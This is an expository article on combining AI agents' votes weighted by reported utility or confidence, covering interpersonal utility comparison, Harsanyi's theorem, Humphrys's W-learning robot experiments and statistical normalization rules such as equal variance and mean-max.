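# Weighting AI agents' votes by how strongly they say they care

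## Why reported utilities are hard to add up

Several AI agents often have to make one decision together, such as which way a robot turns, which plan a set of programs carries out, or which answer a group of language models returns. An agent here is any software system that submits a report to a group decision. The simplest procedure gives each agent one vote, while others let each agent attach a number to its vote, either for how much it cares about the outcome or for how sure it is of its answer, and give more weight to votes with larger numbers. Engineers tried versions of this with robots and automated planners in the 1990s, and they now try them with language models. The weighted procedures all combine numbers that come from different agents. Economists long ago encountered the problems of combining such numbers from different people, and they developed most of the theory.

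The reason to ask agents for utilities is that a vote count does not measure how much each agent cares about the outcome. If ten agents share a computer and must choose between two schedules, nine of them might finish one minute earlier under the first schedule, while the tenth finishes three hours later. With one vote each, the first schedule wins nine to one, although it saves nine minutes in total and adds 180. The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives an everyday example. Someone deciding which friend should have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will want to know who would enjoy it most, and they can't learn that from how each friend ranks concerts against other evenings out.

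The scheduling case is easy because a minute is the same length for every agent. Most preferences do not come in minutes.

### Utility functions and rescaling

A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds. In an ordinal function, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as scores of 100, 2 and 1. In a cardinal function, the gaps between the numbers also matter, so we can compare the step from the worst outcome to the middle one with the step from the middle one to the best.

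An agent's choices between gambles give meaning to the gaps between its utilities. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions, its choices always maximize the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not form a cycle. Any outcome it ranks between two others must be exactly as good to it as some gamble between those two. Mixing the same third gamble into two others must not change which of the two it prefers.

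The proof also shows how to build the utility function. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. For any outcome Y in between, the agent compares getting Y for certain with a gamble that yields either the best outcome or the worst. The utility of Y is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the two. If that probability is 70 percent, the utility of Y is 0.7.

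The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. Using 20 and 50 instead would have put Y at 41 and described the same agent equally well. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. This change of numbers is called rescaling, and it works like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Rescaling preserves the ratios between gaps, so the step from worst to Y covers 70 percent of the range on every scale. With only two outcomes, there is just one gap and therefore no ratio, so one agent's preferences contain no information about strength. A report of 10 against 0 describes the same preferences as a report of 1 against 0.

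Much of machine learning represents preferences this way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that several standard methods for training AI on human choices assume that people choose according to a utility or reward function. They doubt that assumption for people and do not think it necessary for AI systems, which designers could build with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents. A language model that has to score an option from 0 to 10 will produce a score whether or not it has a utility function. Even when agents satisfy all four conditions, their utilities are hard to add up.

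### An example with three agents

Three agents must choose between options A and B, and the option with the higher total wins.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

A wins by 10 to 8, although two of the three agents prefer B, because agent 1 reports a larger utility difference between the two outcomes than the other two agents combined. The size of this difference is the intensity of an agent's preference, and it is supposed to affect the result in this way.

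If agent 2 doubles its numbers, reporting 0 for A and 8 for B, then B wins by 12 to 10. Agent 2's preferences have not changed, since it still prefers B and would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles. Any factor above 1.5 would also have made B win. Adding a constant makes no difference. If agent 2 adds 100 to both of its original numbers, the totals become 110 and 108, and A still wins by two. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the multiplier, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not determine.

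Agent 2's 4 might have become an 8 in two ways. Agents 1 and 3 may count in dollars while the engineers who built agent 2 had it count in half-dollars, in which case its 8 is accurate but in a different unit. Or agent 2 may count in dollars like the others, expect to lose by 10 to 8, and report 8 in order to win. The two reports look identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the first case among human voters who award grades. Some grade more harshly than others, so an A from one voter need not be a stronger signal than a B from another. It treats deliberate misreporting separately, as manipulation. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report, and simple addition fails that test.

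Differences in units and exaggeration need different remedies. If agents use different units, a normalization rule can rescale their numbers to a shared standard before anyone adds them. If agents exaggerate, the remedy is to change what they stand to gain, for instance by charging an agent when its report changes the result. Normalization doesn't stop an agent that knows the rule from tailoring its report to that rule, and a charge makes an honest agent with unusual units pay without correcting the units.

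Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government*, study an AI policymaker that acts on the utilities citizens report. They require every report to lie between a common minimum and maximum, but add that this does not make the utilities comparable. Two agents can both use a scale from 0 to 10 and still put very different things at 10.

### The dispute over comparing one agent with another

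A claim that one agent's gain is larger or smaller than another agent's loss is called an interpersonal comparison, a term from economics that is also used when the agents aren't people. The best-known case against such comparisons is in Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins criticized the argument that redistributing money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound matters less to the rich. He accepted that each person values additional income less the more of it they have, but denied that this supports any conclusion about two different people.

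Robbins based his argument on what an observer could test. If two economists disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking both men would not settle it, since each may insist that his own satisfaction is greater. Measuring their bloodstreams would not help, because "that would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". If someone claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as everybody else, nobody could refute him. Robbins was still content to compare citizens by treating them as equally capable of satisfaction, provided everyone understood this as a convention and not as a finding.

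Utilities are still hard to compare between software agents, even though an engineer can open a program and read the stored numbers. The 8 in agent 2's memory is in whatever unit its builders picked, and doubling all of the agent's rewards would not change its choices.

Harsanyi thought that economists influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. He argued that people's tastes differ because their genes, upbringing and experience differ, and that the same psychological laws govern how these causes affect each person's satisfaction. We know these laws poorly, so our comparisons will often be wrong, but that does not make them meaningless. He allowed that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure admirers of very esoteric abstract art really get from it. This is a reasonable answer to Robbins for humans, but it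 is weaker for a group made up of, say, a route planner and two language models from different companies, because it is far from obvious that they share any such laws.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that looks at first like a way round all this. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out for a fixed, finite population and all gambles over a finite set of outcomes. It has three conditions:

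1. The group's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. Each individual's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every individual ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them also ranks it strictly higher, so does the group (the Pareto condition).

The group therefore ranks gambles by the expected sum of individual utilities, given a suitable utility function for each individual.

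In the proof, the Pareto condition makes the group's value for a gamble depend only on the individuals' utilities. The expected-utility axioms make both the group and the individuals value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, so an even chance of two outcomes is worth the midpoint between them. The function from the individuals' utilities to the group's value must therefore preserve averages, and the functions that do this are weighted sums, possibly plus a constant.

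The words "a suitable choice" limit what the theorem shows. For the numbers the agents actually reported, it guarantees only that some set of positive weights reproduces the group's ranking. In the example, A wins whenever 10 times agent 1's weight exceeds 4 times the combined weight of agents 2 and 3, so A wins with weights of 1, 1 and 1, but B wins with weights of 1, 2 and 1. A group using any positive weights satisfies all three conditions. Doubling an agent's weight has the same effect as doubling its numbers, so a theorem that holds for every choice of unit cannot determine the weights. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. She notes that a plain sum of utilities that come from separate individual rankings "is not even well-defined".

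Harsanyi's second argument for equal weights relies on the disputed comparison between agents. The argument is about what an impartial observer would prefer if they had the same chance of turning out to be any member of the group. Equal chances do give equal weights, but the observer still has to weigh being agent 1 under option A against being agent 2 under option B.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities built from gambles may not measure how good an outcome is for someone, since the axioms don't require well-being to follow the same scale. Greaves thinks this is largely a dispute about words, because "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory provided one. The dispute concerns the scale for a single individual, so resolving it would not show how to convert one individual's utilities into another's.

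### Grades of comparability

Comparability comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes these degrees by which changes to the numbers count as mere changes of notation. Those changes must not affect the group's decision.

| Grade | Changes that must not affect the decision | What the grade permits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each agent's numbers times its own positive factor, plus its own constant | With three or more options, no rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
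| Units only | One common factor for all agents, but a separate constant for each | Adding up |
| Full | One common factor and one common constant | Adding up, or judging by the worst-off agent |

The conditions in the first row are the economist Kenneth Arrow's. A rule must handle every possible set of reports and produce a consistent ranking. It must also follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only the reports about those two, and let no single agent dictate the result. Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can meet all these conditions when there are three or more options. Sen later showed that cardinal utilities do not help if they cannot be compared across individuals. With two options, majority voting meets these conditions, but it ignores intensity. Berdoz and Wattenhofer apply the same grades of comparability to their AI policymaker. When they also require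 that all citizens have equal influence, adding utilities is the only rule left under units-only comparability.

Adding utilities requires only a common unit, but a rule that favors the worst-off agent also requires a common zero point. In the example, the lowest utility is originally 0 under both options. Adding 1 to both of agent 1's utilities makes the totals 11 for A and 9 for B, so A still wins the sum by two. But the lowest utility is now 0 under A and 1 under B, so the worst-off rule chooses B. A designer who wants to weight votes by intensity therefore needs only a common unit, though that unit still has to come from somewhere. In Robbins's view, the designer may stipulate one, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

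### Confidence and intensity

Some agents report how sure they are instead of how much they care. Confidence is the probability an agent states that its answer is correct. It is about the facts rather than what the agent wants, so an agent can be 99 percent sure of something that makes no difference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats combining judgements separately from combining preferences. One of its examples is an expert panel that must judge whether greenhouse-gas concentrations will exceed some threshold by 2050, a prediction that can eventually be checked.

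Confidence also has the same unit for every agent. Any agent that says 0.8 should be right about 80 times in 100. Given enough questions with known answers, anyone can check how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is known as calibration. Robbins found no test of this kind for satisfaction. Agents can still be overconfident, or overstate their confidence to make their answer prevail, but either will show up in their record over many questions.

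A loosely worded prompt can easily produce scores that mix how much an agent values a result with how likely it thinks that result is. Suppose two agents each score an option at 6 out of 10. The first is certain that the option will work and values the result at 6. The second values the result at 10, gives the option a 60 percent chance of working, and values failure at 0. Both have an expected utility of 6, but proof that the option works should raise the second agent's score to 10 and leave the first agent's unchanged.

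## Learning modules that compete to steer one robot

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, put several learning agents inside one simulated robot and had each of them back its preferred action with a number. A fixed formula computes each number from what the agent has learned, so no agent can exaggerate. The agents' numbers may still be in different units, and the experiments show how that affects a group decision when every report is honest. The resulting University of Cambridge doctoral thesis, Humphrys (1997), has the same title and adds proofs and experimental details.

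### The house robot

The robot moves around a grid that represents a house and serves as a security camera, a smoke alarm and a vacuum cleaner. People walk through at random and leave dirt behind. The robot should follow strangers and keep out of the family's way, but it has to get close to a person to tell which they are. It should also pick up dirt, return to its plug to recharge and empty its bag, and put out fires by moving onto them. At each step it can move in one of eight directions or stay still.

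Humphrys scored the robot on all of this with one points system, the global reward. The robot gains 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It loses 1 point for getting in the way of family. It also loses 0.1 on every step while a stranger is in the house unseen and 0.1 on every step while a fire burns, with a further 0.5 if the fire is large.

The agents learn by Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-value, written Q(x, a), is an agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state x and chooses the best actions from then on. Later rewards count for less. In these experiments a reward one step away counts for 0.6 of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.36. After each action the agent sees its reward r and the new state y, and it moves its estimate toward

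r + 0.6 × (the highest Q-value in state y).

An action that earns nothing but leads to a state worth 1 is therefore worth 0.6.

A single Q-learner trained on the global reward averaged 6.285 points per 100 steps. The robot can be in about 1.2 million states, too many for the learner to visit, so it had to generalize with a neural network and missed much of what mattered. A hand-written program that dealt with fires first, then people, then dirt scored 8.612. Hierarchical Q-learning, a design by Long-Ji Lin, scored 13.641. In this design, each of five agents learned one task from its own reward, and a switch learned from the global reward which agent to obey in each state. The agents sent the switch only an action, with no number attached, so the size of their private rewards made no difference.

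### Turning Q-values into votes

Humphrys then asked whether the agents could decide among themselves which one steers the robot, using a switch that picks the agent with the highest number. He used eight agents, concerned with dirt, the plug, open space, walls, identifying people, watching strangers, avoiding family, and fire. At each step an agent earns either a fixed reward or nothing, depending on one condition.

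Under the rule he calls W=Q, each agent backs its favourite action with a number equal to that action's Q-value. Under W-learning, the number is the agent's loss, which is the Q-value of its favourite action minus what it gets when the robot takes another agent's action. Under collective happiness, the robot adds up all the agents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total, even if no agent proposed it.

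His example has two agents and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Loss if the other agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 | |

W=Q compares the agents' highest values, 1.1 and 0.9, and takes action 1, which gives agent 2 nothing. W-learning compares what each agent would lose if the other got its way, 0.1 and 0.9, and takes action 2. Collective happiness adds up the agents' values for each action and also takes action 2, by 1.9 to 1.1. W=Q looks like the worst of the three rules, because under action 2 agent 1 loses only 0.1 and agent 2 gains 0.9.

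That judgement assumes that the two agents' numbers are in the same unit. If we multiply agent 1's Q-values by ten, they become 11 and 10. Agent 1's preferences are unchanged, but its loss is now 1, which is larger than agent 2's 0.9, so W-learning switches to action 1. Collective happiness also switches, because action 1 now totals 11 and action 2 totals 10.9. Any factor above 9 switches both methods to action 1.

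W=Q chooses action 1 both times, but only because agent 1 was already ahead. Multiplying agent 2's original values by 1.3 would be enough to reverse the choice. W=Q also depends on each agent's zero point. Humphrys notes that an agent with rewards of 1.5 and 1.1 has the same losses as one with rewards of 0.4 and 0, so W-learning treats the two identically. But the first agent collects an extra 1.1 at every step whatever happens, so its Q-values are all 2.75 higher and it would win far more often under W=Q. W=Q therefore requires a common zero in addition to the common unit needed to compare losses.

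### How W-learning estimates a loss

An agent may not know what another agent's action will do to it, so W-learning estimates the loss from experience. Each agent i keeps a number W_i(x) for each state x, and every step goes as follows:

1. Each agent names its best action, a_i, and submits W_i(x).
2. The robot carries out the action of the agent with the highest number.
3. The robot reaches a new state y, and each agent receives its own reward r_i.
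4. Every agent except the winner works out its shortfall, which is Q_i(x, a_i) − (r_i + 0.6 × the highest Q_i in state y).
5. Each of those agents replaces W_i(x) with (1 − α)·W_i(x) + α·(shortfall). The learning rate α is 1 the first time, then 1/2, then 1/3, which makes W_i(x) the average of its shortfalls so far.

Suppose agent 1 leads at first in the original example. Agent 2 expects 0.9 but gets 0, so its number rises to 0.9 and it takes the lead. Agent 1 then expects 1.1 but gets 1, so its number settles at 0.1 and agent 2 keeps control in that state.

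The winner's number stays as it is. A winner gets what it expected, so its average shortfall is zero, and updating would pull its number toward zero until another agent overtook it. The same would then happen to the new winner, and the competition would never end. All the numbers start at zero or below so that no agent keeps control of a state merely because its number started high.

When all agents choose from the same actions, as they do in the house, each agent already has a Q-value for the current leader's proposed action. It can calculate its loss directly by subtracting that value from the Q-value of the action it prefers. In negotiated W-learning, the robot starts each step with a random leader whose number is zero. The other agents calculate their losses under the leader's action, and the agent with the largest loss takes over if its loss exceeds the leader's number. This repeats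 until no agent's loss is large enough to replace the leader. With eight agents, the process can take at most nine rounds, and it took 2.3 on average.

### The scores

| Method | How the robot chooses | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | One learner trained on the global reward | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program | Fixed priorities | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial view | Highest estimated loss, from what each agent senses | 13.446 |
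| Hierarchical Q-learning | A switch learns which agent to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full view | Highest estimated loss, from everything the robot senses | 14.871 |
| W=Q | Highest Q-value | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | Losses calculated from Q-values, in rounds | 18.212 |

W=Q beat both kinds of W-learning that estimate losses from experience, and only negotiated W-learning did better. This is partly because nearly every task in the house is a matter of moving toward or away from something. Two actions that are almost equally good for agent 1 are probably moves in similar directions, so they are almost equally good for agent 2 as well. In the example, agent 2's value for action 1 would then be about 0.8 instead of 0. Both actions would total 1.9, and the group would lose nothing if W=Q ignored agent 2.

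The estimates were also poor. In the partial-view version, the fire agent senses only the direction of smoke and whether a wall is in the way. It can't tell whether the dirt agent is pulling the robot away from the fire or heading the same way, so it submits the same number in both situations, an average over the two. The full-view version could tell them apart, but Humphrys trained it with randomly chosen winners, so it learned the average loss over all possible winners instead of the loss under the actual one. Negotiated W-learning also compares losses but has neither defect, and its score suggests that the problem was the estimates rather than the idea of comparing losses.

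In a different environment W=Q could do much worse, and no choice of units would fix this. Humphrys adds a second state to the example in which the agents' positions are swapped, so that agent 1 now loses a lot if it doesn't get its way and agent 2 loses little. The best choice is action 2 in both states. W=Q chooses it in the first state only if agent 2's numbers grow by more than 22 percent, and in the second only if they shrink by more than 18 percent. The loss rule gets both states right with the original numbers, and still would if agent 2's numbers were multiplied or divided by up to nine.

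Humphrys did not test collective happiness, and he expected it to do badly with many agents. In his example, one agent values two actions at 10 and 0, while six others value them at 3 and 5. The totals are 28 and 30, so the second action wins, although the single agent loses 10 and each of the others would have lost only 2 under the first action. He argues that such a large gap usually means the agent can't get back to this state, and that the robot may lose that agent's contribution for good. This is only partly convincing, because a Q-value already includes future rewards, though it discounts them so steeply that a reward ten steps away counts for less than one percent of its size.

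Small differences between the scores in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Each score is the best that Humphrys found for its method. For the W methods, it is the best of many candidates, some of which may have scored well by chance in their test runs.

### How the reward sizes were set

If no agent's unit is more correct than another's, something else has to decide how large each agent's rewards should be. Humphrys proves that for an agent with two possible rewards, r for a good event and s otherwise, the loss in any state is

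W = c × (r − s),

where c depends on the state and on which agent is winning, but not on r or s. The agent's favourite action is the same for any r above s. Increasing r therefore leaves its behaviour unchanged when it is alone and wins it more states when it has competitors. If the wall agent's reward were 1 and all the others were 0.001, the wall agent would win almost everywhere, and the robot would spend its time standing still beside a wall.

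He set the sizes with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps and recombines the best of a set of candidates. Each candidate was a list of eight reward sizes. The agents learned their Q-values once, with every reward set to 1. To test a candidate, the program multiplied those values by the candidate's sizes, ran the competition, and scored the robot on the global reward over 20,000 steps. The search kept 60 candidates at a time and ran for 30 generations. Only the ratios between the sizes matter, because multiplying all eight by the same number doesn't change which agent wins.

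The reward sizes it found do not measure how much each task is worth. The global reward gives five times as much for a fire as for a piece of dirt. In the best robots, though, the fire agent's reward was 0.72 times the dirt agent's under partial-view W-learning, 1.08 times under W=Q, and 0.39 times under negotiated W-learning. An agent needs only enough strength to win the states where winning matters, and how much it needs depends on the voting rule and on what the other agents are doing. The plug agent's reward was just 0.01 in two of these robots. That was enough in the W-learning robot because the agent that seeks open space often took the robot past the plug anyway.

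So the W methods did use the global reward, even though the agents never saw it. Humphrys asks whether this gave the W methods an unfair advantage over the two methods that learned from that reward directly. He answers that a designer could instead watch the robot and strengthen any agent whose task it neglects. This is sensible, but the designer's judgement then replaces the global reward as the outside measure.

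An outside measure can also be wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, reaching the plug earned 1 point instead of 0.1. The search found reward sizes that scored 29.590, and the best policy was to keep jumping in and out of the plug.

### Later experiments

Surmeli and Gross (2002), in *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, tried these rules on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot. One agent avoided obstacles, one looked for blue patches and one kept away from red. The score was the sum of the three agents' rewards. A single learner trained on that sum got 6.6, against 2.3 for negotiated W-learning, 1.9 for collective happiness and 1.3 for learned W-learning. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 2.5 to 4.3 for these four methods. Surmeli and Gross partly blamed the use of one fixed weight per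 agent in every state, when different weights worked better in different states.

Their result also shows that dividing a task among agents does not always help. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, found that it did help in a simulation where an agent had to keep several internal quantities in balance. Using a separate Q-learner for each quantity required less experience than using a single network and coped better with unfamiliar disturbances.

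In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested the change of units directly. They simulated a rabbit with one agent for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf, and added up the agents' Q-values. When they multiplied the wolf agent's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that agent, the rabbit's score fell. The same multiplication did no harm when they replaced the sum with an arbitrator that learns which agent to obey from a separate score for food and survival, much as Lin's switch did. An outside measure can therefore put the agents' values on a common scale or remove the need for one.

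W-learning is still in use. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, used an existing neural-network version, deep W-learning, to balance a web server's response time against its costs. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, compared deep W-learning with a system in which the agents learn what to bid. Their simulated robot has one agent per cat and feeds cats that wander off if they wait too long. Its score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. Deep W-learning scored −10.27. The bidding system scored 72.52 when every agent was penalised in proportion to its bid, and 49.44 when only the winner was. A single learner scored 51.78 with its best reward design.

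Agents that choose their own bids can exaggerate, and without the charge all of them overbid and the robot did worse. But the charge does not put bids on a common scale. An agent with rewards ten times larger can bid ten times as much and still come out ahead. This did not matter in the main test, because the agents were identical copies with equal rewards. When Shabadi and Mallik added an agent for recharging the battery, they had to boost its bids by an amount that depended on the battery level.

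### Without an outside measure

Humphrys needed a score for the whole robot to compare sets of reward sizes and find good exchange rates. A robot controlled by its wall agent and a robot that puts out fires both follow the same voting rule correctly, and the designer can't tell from the agents' Q-values which robot to prefer.

Humphrys considered removing the units by dividing each agent's loss by the spread of its Q-values. Multiplying an agent's rewards by ten would then multiply both the loss and the spread by ten, leaving its vote unchanged. He rejected the idea because he wanted some agents to be stronger than others, and the division would have removed his means of adjusting their strength. This objection matters much less to a designer who has no score to guide those adjustments.

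## Rescaling utilities so that each agent counts equally

A designer who has no score for the whole group can still rescale each agent's utilities so that all agents' utilities are equally large by some statistical measure. This removes differences in units, as dividing by the spread of the Q-values would have done in Humphrys's robot. But many measures would remove them, and the same preferences can produce different winners depending on which measure the designer uses.

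### Three scales

Agent i assigns utility u_i(x) to option x. Each rule below divides u_i by a scale s_i and chooses the option x with the highest sum of u_i(x)/s_i over all agents.

| Rule | Scale s_i |
|---|---|
| Equal range | Agent i's highest utility minus its lowest |
| Equal variance | The standard deviation of agent i's utilities over the options |
| Mean-max | Agent i's highest utility minus its mean utility |

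In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) studied the first rule, which rescales each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. They derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Score voting gives the same totals if every agent puts its favourite option at the top of the scale, its least favourite at the bottom and the rest in proportion.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues for equal variance. The paper is mainly about one person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right, but the problem has the same form, with theories in place of agents.

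The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on these rules, found mean-max the most appealing. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he explains that an agent's mean utility is what it can expect from a random choice, and its highest utility is what it would get if it decided alone. Mean-max therefore rescales utilities so that every agent would gain the same amount by deciding alone instead of leaving the choice to chance.

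With only two options, all three rules become majority voting, because each agent has a single utility gap and the rules scale all these gaps to the same size. In the earlier example of ten agents and two computer schedules, the first schedule still wins nine to one, although the tenth agent loses three hours under it. Normalized utilities can show how strong a preference is only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so there must be at least three options.

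### Four options and a fifth

Agents X and Y must choose from four options, and someone may later add option E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Choosing A over C gives X one more unit of utility and Y one less, so the winner depends only on the size of each agent's unit after rescaling, which is 1/s_i. With the first four options, both agents' utilities have a range of 1, so A, C and D tie under equal range. The standard deviation is 0.433 for X's utilities and 0.5 for Y's, so under equal variance X's unit becomes 2.31 and Y's becomes 2.00, and A wins. The next table gives X's unit first and Y's second.

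| Options on the list | Equal range | Equal variance | Mean-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 and 1: tie | 2.12 and 2.12: tie | 1.50 and 1.50: tie |
| A, B, C, D | 1 and 1: tie | 2.31 and 2.00: A | 1.33 and 2.00: C and D |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 and 0.5: A | 2.50 and 1.34: A | 1.25 and 1.25: tie |

Option E can't win under any of these rules, because B is just as good for X and better for Y. But adding E widens Y's range from 1 to 2, which halves the weight of Y's preferences among the other four options. Equal range now picks A, even though neither agent has changed its mind about those four.

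An ally of X who helps draw up the list can therefore win the vote for X by proposing something that Y hates. This works better the more Y hates it. If E were worth −9 to Y, Y's unit would shrink to 0.1. Y's allies can do the same with an option that X hates, and nobody has to lie about their preferences. When planning agents suggest their own candidate plans, every agent can do this.

### The argument for equal variance

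Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by what they call the principle of equal say, the principle that theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence over their decisions. Their main example against equal range is Sophie, who is 99 percent sure of a form of utilitarianism and gives 1 percent to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. Equal range makes a lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The absolutist theory sorts almost everything into two groups, so its full range is at stake in many everyday choices, while the utilitarian theory reaches its extremes only in cases that Sophie will never face.

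They also give two mathematical arguments. The first treats an agent's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point. An agent that is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where all coordinates are equal, and it has no influence on the choice. The distance from that line can then serve as a measure of influence. The nearest point on the line has the agent's mean utility m in every coordinate, so the distance is

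√((u₁ − m)² + (u₂ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²),

which is √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for all agents, equal distances mean equal variances.

This result depends on using straight-line distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the distance from the line is half the agent's range, and the same argument supports equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice. The argument still counts against mean-max, which matches none of the natural distances they consider.

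Their second argument is about how much an agent would gain from a little more weight. Suppose there are two options, and nobody can predict how the other agents' totals will differ. If the agent's rescaled utilities for the two options differ by d, a small extra weight changes the winner with a probability proportional to the size of d. The agent then gains d, so its expected gain is proportional to d². Averaged over all pairs of options, d² is twice the variance of the agent's rescaled utilities, so equal variance gives every agent the same expected gain. If we count only the chance of changing the winner, the argument supports yet another rule, which equalizes the average size of d instead of the variance.

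Equal variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, and that is a fair reason to prefer it if the aim is equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that a theory with little at stake should count for little. The same objection applies to a robot's wall-avoiding module, and Humphrys wanted some modules to be stronger than others.

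### Copies, coin flips and the choice of list

Both agents in the example see D as an exact copy of C. Adding D to A, B and C breaks a tie in favour of X under equal variance, and in favour of Y under mean-max. Equal range ignores copies, because they cannot change an agent's highest or lowest utility. It is the only rule Armstrong compares that does so, which is awkward for him because he considers it the crudest.

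He thinks another defect of equal variance is more worrying. Suppose the options are whole plans, which specify what to do in each situation. X cares only about a yes-or-no choice in situation 1, Y cares only about one in situation 2, and the two situations are equally likely. Their utilities then have the same standard deviation. Now suppose that in situation 2 a document is equally likely to be in blue or black ink, and a plan can specify a different choice for each colour. Nobody cares about the ink, but Y's utility for a random plan is now an average over two independent choices, so it varies less. Y's standard deviation falls by 29 percent, and equal variance therefore scales Y's utilities up by 41 percent. Equal range and mean-max avoid this defect because the ranges and means stay the same.

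A designer can fix the first problem by weighting the options, for example by giving C and D half a share each. Whoever sets the weights then decides how much influence each agent has.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues go further. They would normalize each agent's utilities once, over all the decisions that might come up, weighting each decision by how likely it was before any evidence came in. Adding E to one day's list would then change nothing. The tenth agent in the scheduling example could also count for more in this decision than in most others, because three hours is a lot compared with what it usually has at stake.

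Normalizing each decision separately also leads to cycles. Suppose three agents rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. When only two options are available, normalization amounts to majority voting, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The broader method avoids this, but it requires a probability for every decision the group might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this makes it much harder to use, and say they are describing the correct choice rather than a practical procedure. A designer who needs a procedure has to make up the probabilities. If the designer includes many decisions in which agent Y could lose badly, Y will have less influence in all the others.

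Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, over a sequence of choices, variance normalization can recommend a course of action that is worse than the opposite course according to every theory under consideration.

Armstrong later tried to do without the list. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces the random option in mean-max with the choice of a randomly picked agent. An agent's scale is then the utility of its favourite option minus the utility it can expect if a random agent decides. X and Y would each get their way half the time, so both have a scale of 0.5 and the result is a tie. Adding or removing D and E doesn't change this, because an option that is nobody's favourite no longer affects the scales.

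However, an agent's scale now depends on who else is in the group. Suppose nine agents want one option and a tenth wants another. If a randomly chosen agent decided, each of the nine could expect a utility of 0.9, which leaves a scale of 0.1, while the tenth has a scale of 0.9. Dividing by these scales gives the nine a total weight of 90 against 1.1 for the tenth, or about 81 to 1, whereas a plain vote would give 9 to 1. Armstrong calls this double counting and knows of no fix that doesn't cause other problems.

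### Why no rule escapes

Armstrong notes that a normalization that respects unanimous preferences can be neither independent of irrelevant options nor immune to lying, unless one agent dictates the result. Independence means that the group's ranking of A against C depends only on what the agents report about A and C. Each agent then contributes only the difference between its utilities for A and C. Normalizing removes the unit of that difference and leaves only which option the agent prefers, so the rule uses rankings alone and Arrow's theorem applies.

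Dhillon and Mertens draw the opposite lesson from this. We can only tell whether one agent prefers A to C more strongly than another prefers C to A by looking at how both agents compare A and C with other options. If such differences are to count, other options must therefore affect the result. According to the abstract of *Relative Utilitarianism*, their main change to Arrow's conditions was to let the group's ranking depend on the intensity of preferences. This is a good defence of some dependence on the list of options, but it leaves open who should draw up the list.

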